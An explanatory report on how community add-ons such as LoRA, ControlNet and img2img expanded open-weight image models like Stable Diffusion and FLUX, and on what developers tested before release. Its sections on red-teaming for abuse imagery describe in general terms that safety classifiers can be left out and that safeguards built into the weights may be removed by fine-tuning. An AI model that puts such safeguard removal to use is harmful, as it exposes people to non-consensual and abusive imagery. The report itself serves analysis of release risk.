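# How community add-ons expanded open image models after release

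## What is an open image model, and what counts as an add-on?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights, the millions or billions of trained numbers that determine what the network produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and modify the model. The best-known early example is Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released on 22 August 2022. Within a week, people outside the company had built new tools on top of it.

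The base model is the image model as its developer published it. An add-on is anything third parties add after release to change what the base model can do.

### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise. Earlier ones worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest of them could take the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Much of that computation went into detail too fine for people to notice.

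Rombach and colleagues therefore first trained a separate network called an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture into a small array of numbers, the latent, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from the latent with some loss of detail. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, the encoder in the first Stable Diffusion models shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and keeps four values at each position. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 numbers, and its latent holds 16,384, a forty-eighth as many. When Rombach and colleagues compared compression factors using equal computing resources, models with factors of 1 and 2 trained slowly, a factor of 32 lost too much information, and factors of 4 to 16 balanced speed and detail well.

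The generating happens in this compressed space. During training, the developer adds random noise to the latent of a real picture and the network predicts what that noise was. The quantity to minimise is the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε is the noise, z_t the noisy latent, t the time step, which sets the noise level, y the prompt, τ the text encoder and ε_θ the network's prediction. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly has the network estimate the noise and removes some of it. CompVis used 50 such steps in its evaluations. The decoder then turns the cleaned latent into pixels.

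The text encoder is another separate network, which converts the words of the prompt into lists of numbers. The first Stable Diffusion models use a ready-made one called CLIP and leave it unchanged. Its output reaches the denoising network, a convolutional design known as a U-Net, through an operation called cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Each position in the latent has a query (a row of Q), and each piece of the prompt has a key and a value (rows of K and V). The network scores every query against every key, divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a query, and converts them into proportions that add up to one. It then uses those proportions to mix the values into each position. With the prompt "a red fox in snow", the positions that form the fox should draw mostly on "red" and "fox", and the background mostly on "snow". Three learned matrices, W_Q,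 W_K and W_V, produce the queries, keys and values, so altering them changes the picture that the same prompt produces.

Text is only one form of conditioning, the general term for information that steers generation. Rombach and colleagues designed cross-attention to accept many kinds of conditioning. They also trained a version that worked from layouts, in which labelled boxes mark where objects should go.

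Newer models such as FLUX, from the German company Black Forest Labs, keep the compressed space but use flow matching. The network predicts a velocity that carries a sample from noise to picture, ideally along a straight path, as in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024). These models also replace the U-Net with a transformer. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer in which text and image pass through attention together as one sequence. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhang and Tang, 2024), a survey since updated through 2026, reports that transformers have largely displaced U-Nets since 2024. Both designs consist mostly of large weight matrices, so third parties can modify either, but an add-on trained for one generally will not fit the other.

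### What publishing the weights allows

Black Forest Labs, for example, offers its *FLUX.2* family of models (2025) both through a service and as a download. Customers use the [pro] and [flex] versions through the service. With [flex], they can set the number of denoising steps and the guidance scale, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. They can download the [dev] version, which has 32 billion parameters.

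A service's operator chooses which controls to expose. These can be extensive, and some operators offer fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. But the operator still decides what customers may train, can refuse a request, and can change or withdraw the model. Someone who has the weights can read and overwrite every number in the network, train it on any pictures, connect new modules between its layers, and rewrite the loop that removes the noise. They can do all of this offline, and the developer cannot recall their copy.

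In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Willison (2022) described how Stable Diffusion differed from OpenAI's DALL-E: "They released the whole thing." The release was about 4.2 gigabytes. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the model needed under 10 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card. The company planned for outside development and looked forward to an "open ecosystem" around the model.

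A model can have open weights without being open source. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry, users must request access to the FLUX.2 [dev] weights, the licence is non-commercial, and no list of training data was found. Stable Diffusion's licence permitted commercial use but prohibited certain purposes, such as generating false information. Such terms are legally binding but do not stop a downloaded file from running.

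### Four kinds of add-on

| Kind | What third parties do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | Train the base model further and share the result as a new model | DreamBooth, for teaching a model one particular subject |
| Attached modules | Train a small extra component that works with the unchanged base model | ControlNet, for steering layout and pose |
| New procedures | Run the same weights in a different way | img2img, for starting from a rough picture as well as a prompt |
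| Combining software | Bring models, modules and procedures together in one program | ComfyUI, a popular application for running image models on a PC |

In all four cases, whether something counts as an add-on depends on who makes it. FLUX.2 [klein], a smaller model that Black Forest Labs itself made from FLUX.2, is another base model, but a file that a hobbyist trains to make FLUX.2 produce watercolour-style images is an add-on.

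The kinds of add-on overlap somewhat. Hugging Face's *Load adapters*, a guide from the company that hosts many of these models, uses "adapters" for the products of several training methods, some of which produce an entirely new model while others modify only a small set of weights. In the narrower sense, an adapter is a small trained module that works with an unchanged base model. LoRA, the most common example, is a borderline case because people share it as a separate file, but the file consists of changes to the base model's weights that a user can merge in permanently.

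### LoRA and its arithmetic

Hu, Shen and colleagues developed LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, at Microsoft for large language models, more than a year before Stable Diffusion came out. Their paper, *LoRA* (2021), reports experiments on language models but notes that the principle holds for any dense layer, a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Synced's *Hugging Face Releases LoRA Scripts for Efficient Stable Diffusion Fine Tuning* (2023) credits independent researchers such as Simo Ryu with the idea of applying LoRA to Stable Diffusion.

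Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every entry of a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W and trains a correction to it, so that W becomes

W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and the person training the LoRA chooses a small value for it. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. However, the entries of BA cannot vary freely, because each of its rows is a weighted sum of the same r rows of A. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins.

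A 1280 by 1280 matrix has 1,638,400 entries. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the size of a LoRA as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs, so a rank-16 update to this matrix has 16 × (1280 + 1280) = 40,960 trainable numbers, or 2.5% of the original. At rank 4 the share is about 0.6%.

Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only low-rank changes. In their tests on language models, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better, despite being restricted to such changes. This is less surprising given that the base model has already learned nearly everything the new task requires.

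The complete file is often much less than 2.5% of the model's size, because most LoRAs leave many matrices unchanged. The training script in Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* adds LoRA layers only to the query, key, value and output matrices in the attention parts of the U-Net. These include the matrices through which the prompt acts. For the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices, at rank 4, and cut the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. *Introducing LoRA*, published by Replicate, which sells model hosting, reported that Stable Diffusion LoRAs were around 5 megabytes, compared with several gigabytes for a model retrained with DreamBooth.

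LoRAs are easy to share because they are small. The recipient still needs the base model, but one copy works with every LoRA made for it. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 take up about 354 gigabytes as LoRAs, including the base model, and 35 terabytes as full copies. Training also takes less memory, since the computer does not have to keep the optimiser's running records for the frozen weights.

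Combining LoRAs means adding their changes to the base model's weights. With two LoRAs, a weight matrix W becomes W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂, where s₁ and s₂ set their strengths. Hugging Face's *LoRA Support in Diffusers* explains that, for a single LoRA, a strength of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the full effect, and values in between give a blend. Subtracting the added term restores the original weights. One person can therefore train a LoRA for a character, another for a garment and a third for a drawing style, and a stranger can use all three in one picture. Hugging Face's *Merge LoRAs* explains how to combine them.

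Adding LoRAs together does not always produce the intended picture. *Mixture of LoRA Experts* (2024) describes direct addition as the most common method, and *LoRACLR* (2025) reports that weighted addition suffers from interference between features. Each LoRA is trained separately, so two of them can change the same weights in conflicting ways. *Multi-LoRA Composition for Image Generation* (2024) proposes leaving the files unchanged and applying one LoRA at each denoising step, in rotation. *MultLFG* (2025) compared methods on 480 combinations of two to five LoRAs, and the competing methods sometimes left a burger floating in the air or replaced the requested dress with a different one.

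### Ecosystem uplift

Ecosystem uplift is the gain in a released model's capabilities from add-ons made by others. The nearest published idea concerns language models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) studies post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its initial training. This category is wider because it includes the developer's own improvements.

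Davidson and colleagues also proposed a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score once enhanced, and an unenhanced model would need C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had gains above 5, while the fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They took their data from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single figure, though more in the overall pattern.

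The unit works poorly for some of the most important image add-ons. More general training cannot teach a model the face of a private person whose photographs are not in the training data, but an add-on trained on a few pictures of that person can. C′ then has no finite value, and the ratio is uninformative. For images, it seems better to state uplift task by task, as the difference between what the base model does alone and what it does with the add-ons available at a given date.

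Such a statement also needs a limit on resources. Given enough data and money, third parties could retrain a base model into almost anything, but past some point they would be building a new model. Stable Diffusion v1 took about 150,000 A100 processor-hours to train, according to its CompVis model card. Work clearly counts as uplift if it needs a tiny fraction of that time, and hardly counts if it needs a comparable amount.

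An add-on's uplift also depends on the base model. FLUX.2 accepts up to ten reference pictures without any add-on, so a module that gave an older model a similar ability would add less to FLUX.2.

An add-on can make new things possible, such as depicting a subject that no prompt could produce, or make existing abilities more reliable. Willison had tried to recreate photographs with DALL-E but never got the exact composition from text alone. With img2img, a Reddit user's crude drawing of a domed city in a desert was enough to set the composition of the finished picture. A text prompt might have produced the same composition after thousands of attempts, which is too unreliable to plan work around.

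An add-on can also reduce the skill or money that a task takes. A graphical interface lets people who cannot write code use the model, though it doesn't expand what the weights can generate. NVIDIA worked with ComfyUI on a feature that moves parts of FLUX.2 into a computer's ordinary memory, so that the model runs, somewhat more slowly, on graphics cards with too little memory to hold it. A test that measures only whether a model can produce a certain picture would show no change from either add-on, even if a hundred times as many people could now produce that picture.

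## What did developers test before releasing their models?

### Captions and user preferences, 2022–2023

The first Stable Diffusion models came with a test of how well they illustrated ordinary captions. CompVis, the Munich university group behind them, described the test in its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, a short document that explains the model's training, uses and weaknesses. The group took 10,000 random captions from COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs of common objects. It generated pictures from them at eight guidance settings, from 1.5 to 8, and charted a comparison of the model's checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different stages of training.

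Such a test helps a developer choose between checkpoints, but it reveals very little about how people might misuse the model. The model card offered only lists of weaknesses and prohibited uses as information about misuse.

Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser wrote in the model card that the model could not write legible text and had trouble with requests such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. They also warned that "faces and people in general may not be generated properly", but gave no failure rate. This warning described the base model working from a text prompt. Anyone with the weights could train the model on more faces, so the warning offered limited reassurance to people worried about fake pictures of real people.

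Rombach and Esser took the misuse section of the Stable Diffusion model card from the card for DALL-E Mini, an earlier and smaller model, and noted that it "applies in the same way" to Stable Diffusion. The section prohibits impersonating people without their consent. But its item on sexual content concerns the consent "of the people who might see it", and no item specifically addresses sexual images of real people made without their consent. The Stable Diffusion card reports no test of how easily the model could be used for any of the listed misuses.

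Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the note published with the weights in August 2022, describes two safeguards. The first was a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use and had to accompany every copy of the model. The second was a safety classifier, a separate program that checks finished pictures and removes unwanted ones. Stability AI included it by default but told users that its parameters "can be readily adjusted". Because the classifier was part of the surrounding software, someone running the model at home could leave it out. The company also mentioned using data from beta tests but did not explain what those tests had examined.

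Version 2.0 came out barely three months later, Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*. Stability AI built a safeguard into the weights themselves by filtering explicit material out of the training pictures. Its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* calls the filter's threshold conservative but gives no figure for how often the model still produced explicit images. The evaluation again used 10,000 COCO captions and the same eight guidance settings. The warning about faces and the DALL-E Mini misuse section also reappeared.

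Stability AI was already extending the model itself. The same card lists one version that also takes depth as an input, meaning how far each part of a scene is from the viewer, and another that fills in masked areas of a picture. The company made both by training the new base model for another 200,000 steps. It therefore knew that modest further training could add new kinds of control, yet the card's evaluation covers only text prompts.

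Users soon found that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a well-known game artist, no longer produced the expected style, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, said the company had not deliberately removed artists and attributed the change to a new text encoder. The caption test had not revealed this change. COCO captions describe common objects, so a model can lose a popular style without any obvious effect on its score.

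Stability AI tested SDXL, a much larger model released in July 2023, by asking users to choose their favourite from the outputs of four models. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) reports that SDXL with an additional refinement model won 48.44% of the time and SDXL alone 36.93%, against 7.91% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6.71% for version 2.1. Neither of the standard automatic scores showed this improvement. FID measures how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones, and the CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. If these scores could miss an improvement that was so clear to users, they were unlikely to detect subtler changes.

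Podell and colleagues also mention controllable image editing and image personalisation in their introduction, among the work built on Stable Diffusion. But they compared SDXL only with other base models, and the preference chart is the only evaluation in Stability AI's *SD-XL 1.0-base Model Card*. The card includes the warning about faces for a third time but omits the earlier list of malicious uses.

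### An outside benchmark

In 2023 Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, a group led from Stanford University, introduced a much broader benchmark called HEIM in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*. It covers twelve aspects of a model's performance, including image quality, originality, bias, toxicity and speed. By the researchers' count, earlier evaluations had covered only 11% of the possible pairings of model and aspect, and had missed six aspects entirely.

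For HEIM, Lee and colleagues ran 26 models on 62 sets of prompts and scored the results with 25 metrics. For the human ratings, at least five crowd workers judged each picture. HEIM tested the models after their public release, but it indicates what a thorough test looked like at the time.

Every HEIM test starts from a written prompt. Lee and colleagues list fine-tuning as one way to adapt a model before testing it, but they ran each model "without additional tuning". They did try software that rewrites prompts, which made Stable Diffusion's pictures more attractive to human raters.

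Even so, six of the benchmark's 26 models were versions of Stable Diffusion that third parties had fine-tuned and published. Lee and colleagues treated them as separate models. Openjourney, a version trained on art from the commercial generator Midjourney, had the highest win rate for originality, with an 86% chance of beating a randomly chosen competitor. Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, also a fine-tuned version, shared the top photorealism scores with OpenAI's DALL-E 2. But no model scored above 3 out of 5 for photorealism, while real photographs averaged 4.48.

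Fine-tuning had drawbacks too, as models trained on custom data were more sensitive to changes in a prompt's dialect or in the gender of the people it described. Lee and colleagues also used prompts that were not toxic but were likely to produce inappropriate pictures. Stable Diffusion and two of the fine-tuned versions produced such pictures in over 10% of cases, compared with under 1% for the cleanest models.

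HEIM came close to measuring ecosystem uplift because it compared base models with fine-tuned versions under the same conditions. However, it covered only general-purpose fine-tunes, and tested no ControlNet, no separate LoRA and no model trained on photographs of a particular person. One set of prompts named people from *TIME* magazine's list of the 100 most significant figures in history, but this only tests whether a model can already depict famous people, not whether a user can train it to depict someone new.

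### Testing for severe harms

By 2024 Stability AI was reporting safety tests in its model cards. The card for *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, a model released that June, describes internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce prohibited material. The testers, who worked mainly in English, tried to obtain child sexual abuse material (CSAM), non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), other sexually explicit images, and scenes of gore or extreme violence. The card gives no results and advises developers to run their own tests. The card for a later model, *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium*, is vaguer and refers to red-teaming for "certain harms".

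In a later transparency report covering April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI says that before releasing Stable Diffusion 3, it worked with a British police unit that investigates online child abuse, and that the testers could not get the model to produce CSAM. The company also says it stress-tested all its generative models for this risk and found no problems. It used prompts about adult nudity and sexual activity as indicators of whether a model could produce abuse material.

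These are the company's own figures, and its published summary does not give the number of prompts or the time spent testing. Without that information, a result of zero is hard to interpret, since it may reflect a robust model or an easy test. The result also applies only to the models as Stability AI tested them. The card mentions fine-tuning by users only to say that the acceptable use policy still applies.

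Stability AI's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* meanwhile promotes the same model as perfect for customisation because it is "capable of absorbing nuanced details from small datasets". It also presents realism in hands and faces as a strength, though the earlier cards had routinely warned about faces. The company's transparency report lists "safety LoRAs", which are small weight changes meant to make its models safer, among the methods it applies before release. The company reported no test of what small weight changes by other people could do.

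Two months later, Black Forest Labs, a new company whose team had helped create Stable Diffusion, released FLUX.1. In its launch announcement (Black Forest Labs, 2024), the company compared the models with competitors on visual quality, prompt following, typography, output diversity and the range of picture shapes and sizes. According to *Out of the Black Forest*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, roughly 800 people judged pairs of pictures for these comparisons. The announcement does not mention a safety test.

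### FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs reported far more about FLUX.1 Kontext, which edits uploaded pictures and generates new ones. The company released the weights of the [dev] version in June 2025 and offered [pro] only through its service. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* describes the quality tests, in which people compared the model's edits with those of other open and closed models, including ByteDance's Bagel.

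NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, publishes Black Forest Labs' account of the safety tests. Outside testers examined 21 checkpoints of [pro] and [dev], trying to elicit CSAM and NCII with text prompts alone and with uploaded images. Between tests, Black Forest Labs fine-tuned the models to suppress what the testers had found. The testers then examined the proposed release versions once more. According to the company, both showed "very high resilience", and [dev] held up better than similar open-weight models. The company approved the release on that basis but gave no figures.

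These tests were more relevant to real misuse because they used uploaded images. Testing the first Stable Diffusion models with text prompts could miss most of what people would later do with photographs, because add-ons supplied much of that ability. Kontext could edit photographs from the start, so testers could examine the risk in the unmodified model.

The most detailed results concern FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs released the [dev] version on 25 November 2025 and the smaller [klein] models on 15 January 2026. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that Cinder, an outside testing company, tested early, intermediate and final checkpoints of all five open-weight models. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some with only text and others with one or more pictures. Some prompts requested prohibited images directly, while others disguised the request or asked for changes to an uploaded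 photograph.

People classified the results manually. To identify potential non-consensual intimate imagery, they considered factors such as whether the person was undressed and still identifiable. They also recorded how a model avoided producing a prohibited image, for example by cropping the picture or not following the prompt. These records helped Black Forest Labs refine its training.

The company reports three main findings:

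- The five FLUX.2 models had over ten times fewer vulnerabilities than other popular open-weight models, including models that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had developed or funded.
- Safety training reduced vulnerabilities by 77–98% compared with earlier checkpoints. If an early checkpoint had produced prohibited images for 100 prompts, the released model would do so for between 2 and 23.
- Standard moderation, such as filtering prompts and outputs, could remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities. This applies only where whoever runs the model uses such moderation.

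Black Forest Labs then released [dev] and the two larger [klein] models under a non-commercial licence, and the two smallest under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that permits commercial use. The [klein] models, which the company expected to be the most widely used on personal computers, had the fewest vulnerabilities.

Black Forest Labs commissioned this research and published the results in a post that also promotes its models. The chart shows each model's rate only relative to that of the most vulnerable model, so a tenfold difference could mean 50% against 5% or 1% against 0.1%.

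The comparison may also favour FLUX.2. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the company used feedback from outside tests to guide further safety training before a final test. Its competitors had no such chance to prepare for Cinder's methods. Given its filtered training data and repeated safety training, FLUX.2 was plausibly safer than the others in unmodified form, but the size of the advantage is less certain.

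Black Forest Labs acknowledges the largest gap in its testing, which is that the evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", including fine-tuning and LoRAs. The company expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those of other models, because an attacker would need more skill, data and computing power. It also expects model hubs to remove harmful LoRAs. It provides no measurements to support either expectation.

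This matters for the release decision because the company used the comparison with competitors to assess marginal risk. FLUX.2 seems to add little risk when used exactly as downloaded, since more vulnerable models are already available. But someone willing to train or download a LoRA will care about how the models compare after modification, which Cinder's results do not cover. Black Forest Labs also describes its models as among the most capable available. If the safeguards were easy to remove, that capability would benefit abusers too.

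### Other releases in 2026

Black Forest Labs followed a similar process for FLUX 3 Image Klein, which it released with open weights on 15 October 2026. According to the announcement, reprinted in Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026), the company red-teamed the model internally, Cinder tested it again, and the model had "substantially fewer vulnerabilities" than other popular open-weight models.

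The release included a base version for fine-tuning, and popular tools supported LoRA training from the first day. Black Forest Labs reported that running the model with a LoRA adds around 5% to generation time, but the announcement does not mention a safety test with a LoRA attached.

Alibaba's Qwen team has mostly emphasised quality. When Qwen (2025) released the weights of Qwen-Image in August 2025, the model card highlighted text rendering and precise editing. The team announced Qwen-Image-2.0 in February 2026, at first without public weights, as The Decoder reported. According to the abstract of the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, the model substantially outperformed its predecessors at generation and editing in extensive human evaluations.

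Cinder's tests provide a safety comparison for models linked to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but a competitor paid for it.

The table covers the main releases from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. "No mention" means the documents discussed here report no such test, though the developer may have run one privately.

| Model | Weights released | What the developer reported testing | Did it test a modified version? |
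|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | August 2022 | Image quality on 10,000 COCO captions | No mention |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | November 2022 | Image quality on 10,000 COCO captions | No mention |
| SDXL 1.0 | July 2023 | User preferences among four models, plus automatic quality scores | No mention |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | June 2024 | Red-teaming for severe harms, mainly in English | No mention |
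| FLUX.1 [dev] and [schnell] | August 2024 | Human preferences on several aspects of quality | No mention |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | June 2025 | Editing quality; outside red-teaming with text and uploaded images | No mention |
| FLUX.2 [dev] and [klein] | November 2025 and January 2026 | Outside red-teaming with about 3,800 text and image prompts | No; the company acknowledges this limit |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | October 2026 | Quality and speed; internal and outside red-teaming | Speed with a LoRA; no mention of safety |

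## How did add-ons give users control over layout and pose?

A prompt can ask for a dancer with one arm raised in a narrow hallway, but it cannot practically fix where in the frame the dancer's elbow goes or where the left wall meets the floor. *Text2Thermal* (2026), a paper on generating thermal images, says that text specifies what a scene contains but not its spatial layout. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) gives exact human poses as an example of what remains hard to describe in words.

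*Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, the best-known add-on for controlling layout and pose. It lets the user supply a control image along with the prompt. This can be a pose skeleton (a stick figure marking the joints), an edge map (a line drawing of the outlines), a depth map (in which brightness shows distance), a segmentation map (in which colours show what belongs in each region) or a rough scribble. Existing programs can extract most of these from any photograph, so a user can take the pose from a photograph of one person and use it to generate an astronaut or a chef in the same pose.

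The same programs supply the training data. A pose detector extracts a skeleton from each captioned photograph, and the add-on learns to generate the photograph from the skeleton and caption. Zhang and colleagues collected 200,000 such examples for one of their pose models.

### ControlNet step by step

Zhang and colleagues note that datasets for a specific kind of control usually contain about 100,000 images, 50,000 times fewer than the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Training the whole model on so few images can make it memorise them and lose much of what it had learned. ControlNet avoids this by keeping the original weights unchanged and training a copy of part of the network.

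Take one block of the U-Net, the network that removes the noise. It turns an input x into an output y = F(x; Θ), where Θ stands for the block's trained weights. With a ControlNet attached, the output becomes

y_c = F(x; Θ) + Z(F(x + Z(c; Θ_z1); Θ_c); Θ_z2)

The parts are as follows:

- F(x; Θ) is the original block. Its weights stay frozen.
- Θ_c holds the weights of the trainable copy, which start out identical to Θ.
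- c is the control image, after a small network has reduced it from 512 by 512 pixels to the 64 by 64 grid of the latent.
- Z is a zero convolution. At each position it multiplies the incoming values by a matrix and adds a bias, and every number in the matrix and the bias starts at zero. The inner one, with parameters Θ_z1, feeds the control image into the copy. The outer one, with parameters Θ_z2, adds the copy's result to the original output.

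Before training, the inner zero convolution turns the control image into zeros, so the copy receives only x and computes the same result as the original block. The outer zero convolution then multiplies that result by zero, which leaves y_c = y. Attaching a new ControlNet therefore doesn't change the pictures the model produces. LoRA achieves the same effect by starting the matrix B at zero.

A layer full of zeros can still learn. For a layer that computes W·I + b from an input I, the gradient for W, which determines how training changes W, depends on I rather than on W. The outer zero convolution receives a non-zero input from the copy, so its weights move away from zero at the first update. The gradient that passes back through the layer does depend on W, which is still zero in the first step, so the copy and the inner zero convolution get no training signal until the second.

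In Stable Diffusion, ControlNet copies the 12 encoder blocks and the middle block of the U-Net. It adds the copies' outputs to the original middle block and to the 12 skip connections, which carry information from the encoder to the decoder. Training uses the base model's usual noise-prediction objective, with the control image as an extra input. Zhang and colleagues also replaced half the prompts with empty text, which trains the copy to recognise a house or a face from the control image.

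A ControlNet has 361 million parameters, far more than a typical LoRA and about 42% as many as the U-Net it controls. But the frozen encoder needs no gradients, which limits the memory and time needed for training. On one A100, training with a ControlNet took about 23% more memory and 34% more time per step than training Stable Diffusion without one.

### The sudden start of control

During training, a ControlNet fails to follow its control image for thousands of steps, then suddenly starts to follow it. In the example that Zhang and colleagues published, the model's output did not match the control image at step 6,100 but did at step 6,133. This change usually came within 10,000 steps. The pictures looked good throughout because the base model was intact and the zero convolutions added no random noise to it.

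Later researchers found several causes. *ControlNeXt* (2024) attributes the problem to the slow start of the zero convolutions and to completely freezing the base model. Its redesigned module began to follow the control after a few hundred training steps. *CtrLoRA* (2024) attributes it to the random starting weights of the small network that encodes the control image. When its developers used Stable Diffusion's trained autoencoder instead, the sharp jump disappeared, and the model alternated between following and ignoring the control before settling.

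The training objective is also part of the explanation, according to Sangare, Maglo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Controllable Generation*. A noisy picture is a mixture x_t = αx₀ + σε of the clean picture x₀ and the noise ε. An error in predicting the noise is therefore equivalent to a weighted error in predicting the clean picture:

‖ε − ε_θ‖² = (α²/σ²) · ‖x₀ − x_θ‖²

When the picture is almost pure noise, α and the weight are both close to zero. The model settles the layout at this stage of generation, so the usual objective gives the least weight to the steps that matter most for spatial control. When Sangare and colleagues removed the weighting, the jump came earlier for all four controls they tested.

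Because of this jump, a short trial can be misleading. Someone who stopped training at step 6,000 could easily conclude that the model could not learn the control.

### How well ControlNet worked

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether each part of ControlNet's design was necessary. They gave several versions of it a scribble of a house with a full description, a vague prompt, a contradictory prompt or no prompt. The full design produced suitable pictures in all four cases. A version with small new layers in place of the trainable copy failed when the prompt was vague or missing. A version with ordinary randomly initialised convolutions in place of the zero convolutions did about as badly, apparently because noise early in training damaged what the trainable copy had inherited from the original model.

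They then asked 12 people, ten amateurs and two with training in art or design, to rank the results of five methods on 20 hand-drawn sketches. A method that always came first would score 5.

| Method | Picture quality | Fidelity to the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| ControlNet | 4.22 | 4.28 |
| ControlNet with small new layers instead of the copy | 3.93 | 4.09 |
| Sketch-Guided Diffusion, normal strength | 3.21 | 2.31 |
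| Sketch-Guided Diffusion, high strength | 2.52 | 3.28 |
| PITI, an earlier image-to-image method | 1.10 | 1.02 |

Increasing the strength of Sketch-Guided Diffusion improved its fidelity but reduced its quality, while ControlNet ranked highest on both. The scores are average ranks, so ControlNet's 4.28 for fidelity shows that it usually beat these particular competitors, not how closely its pictures matched the sketches. Its lead over its own simplified version was small for a study with 12 participants.

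A test with segmentation maps gives a better idea of absolute accuracy. Zhang and colleagues generated pictures from the maps, ran a segmentation program on the pictures and compared the new maps with the originals. They measured intersection over union, the area on which two maps agree divided by the area that either covers. ControlNet scored 0.35, the simplified version 0.32, and three older methods between 0.21 and 0.31.

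Real photographs scored only 0.58 because the segmentation program makes mistakes, so that score is the practical maximum rather than 1. ControlNet reached about 60% of it. Two later groups also measured overlaps of about a third for ControlNet using other segmentation programs. ControlNet placed the main regions of a scene much better than text could, but it was far from exact.

### Did control make the pictures worse?

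In the same paper, plain Stable Diffusion had an FID of 6.09, and ControlNet with segmentation maps had an FID of 15.27. FID measures how far generated images are from real pictures, so lower is better. Taken alone, these scores suggest that adding control considerably reduces quality.

Other measurements do not support that reading. The CLIP score for matching the prompt was 0.26 with and without control, and an automatic score for attractiveness barely changed, from 6.32 to 6.31. Zhang and colleagues suggest that controlled pictures are harder to generate, that they had not tuned settings such as the guidance scale for FID, and that developers had already optimised Stable Diffusion for it. They also point out that a control module with no effect would get the base model's FID of 6.09, so a module that fails to control the image can score better than one that succeeds.

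A similar test gave the opposite result. *T2I-Adapter* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a smaller control module at about the same time as ControlNet. It reported that FID improved from 24.68 for plain Stable Diffusion to 16.78 with the segmentation adapter. The two papers used different pictures and procedures, so their figures are not comparable with each other. But since the apparent effect of control changed from a large loss to a large gain between the two tests, FID is weak evidence that control reduces quality, though a small loss remains possible. It is more informative to compare ControlNet's FID of 15.27 with those of other segmentation-controlled methods in the same test, which ranged from 17.92 to 26.28.

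### Matching the developer's own depth model

According to Zhang and colleagues, Stability AI trained its depth version of Stable Diffusion 2 on more than 12 million pictures, using thousands of hours on A100 processors. Zhang's team trained a ControlNet for the same purpose on 200,000 pictures in five days, using a single RTX 3090 Ti, a graphics card sold for gaming PCs.

The 12 participants first studied 100 labelled pictures from each of the two models to learn to tell them apart. They then guessed which model had made each of 200 new pictures. Their average precision was 0.52, with a spread of 0.17, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing.

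The participants judged only which model a picture came from, so they could have missed a difference in how precisely the two models followed the depth maps. Twelve people are also too few to rule out a subtle difference in appearance. The result still matters for ecosystem uplift because, if Stability AI had published the base model and held back the depth version, a skilled outsider with one gaming PC could have trained a model with visibly similar output within a week.

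Other controls needed more computing, but Zhang and colleagues still trained most of them in 100 to 600 A100-hours, at most 0.4% of the time that the first Stable Diffusion took. An edge-map ControlNet trained on only 1,000 pictures produced a recognisable lion, though results improved with more data.

ControlNet also had clear failures. In one example, the module misinterpreted a simple drawing as farmland seen from above, and this error overrode the prompt "a glass of water."

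### Combining controls and moving them between models

Each ControlNet adds a correction to the base model's internal values. To use two at once, the program adds both corrections:

output = base model + pose correction + depth correction

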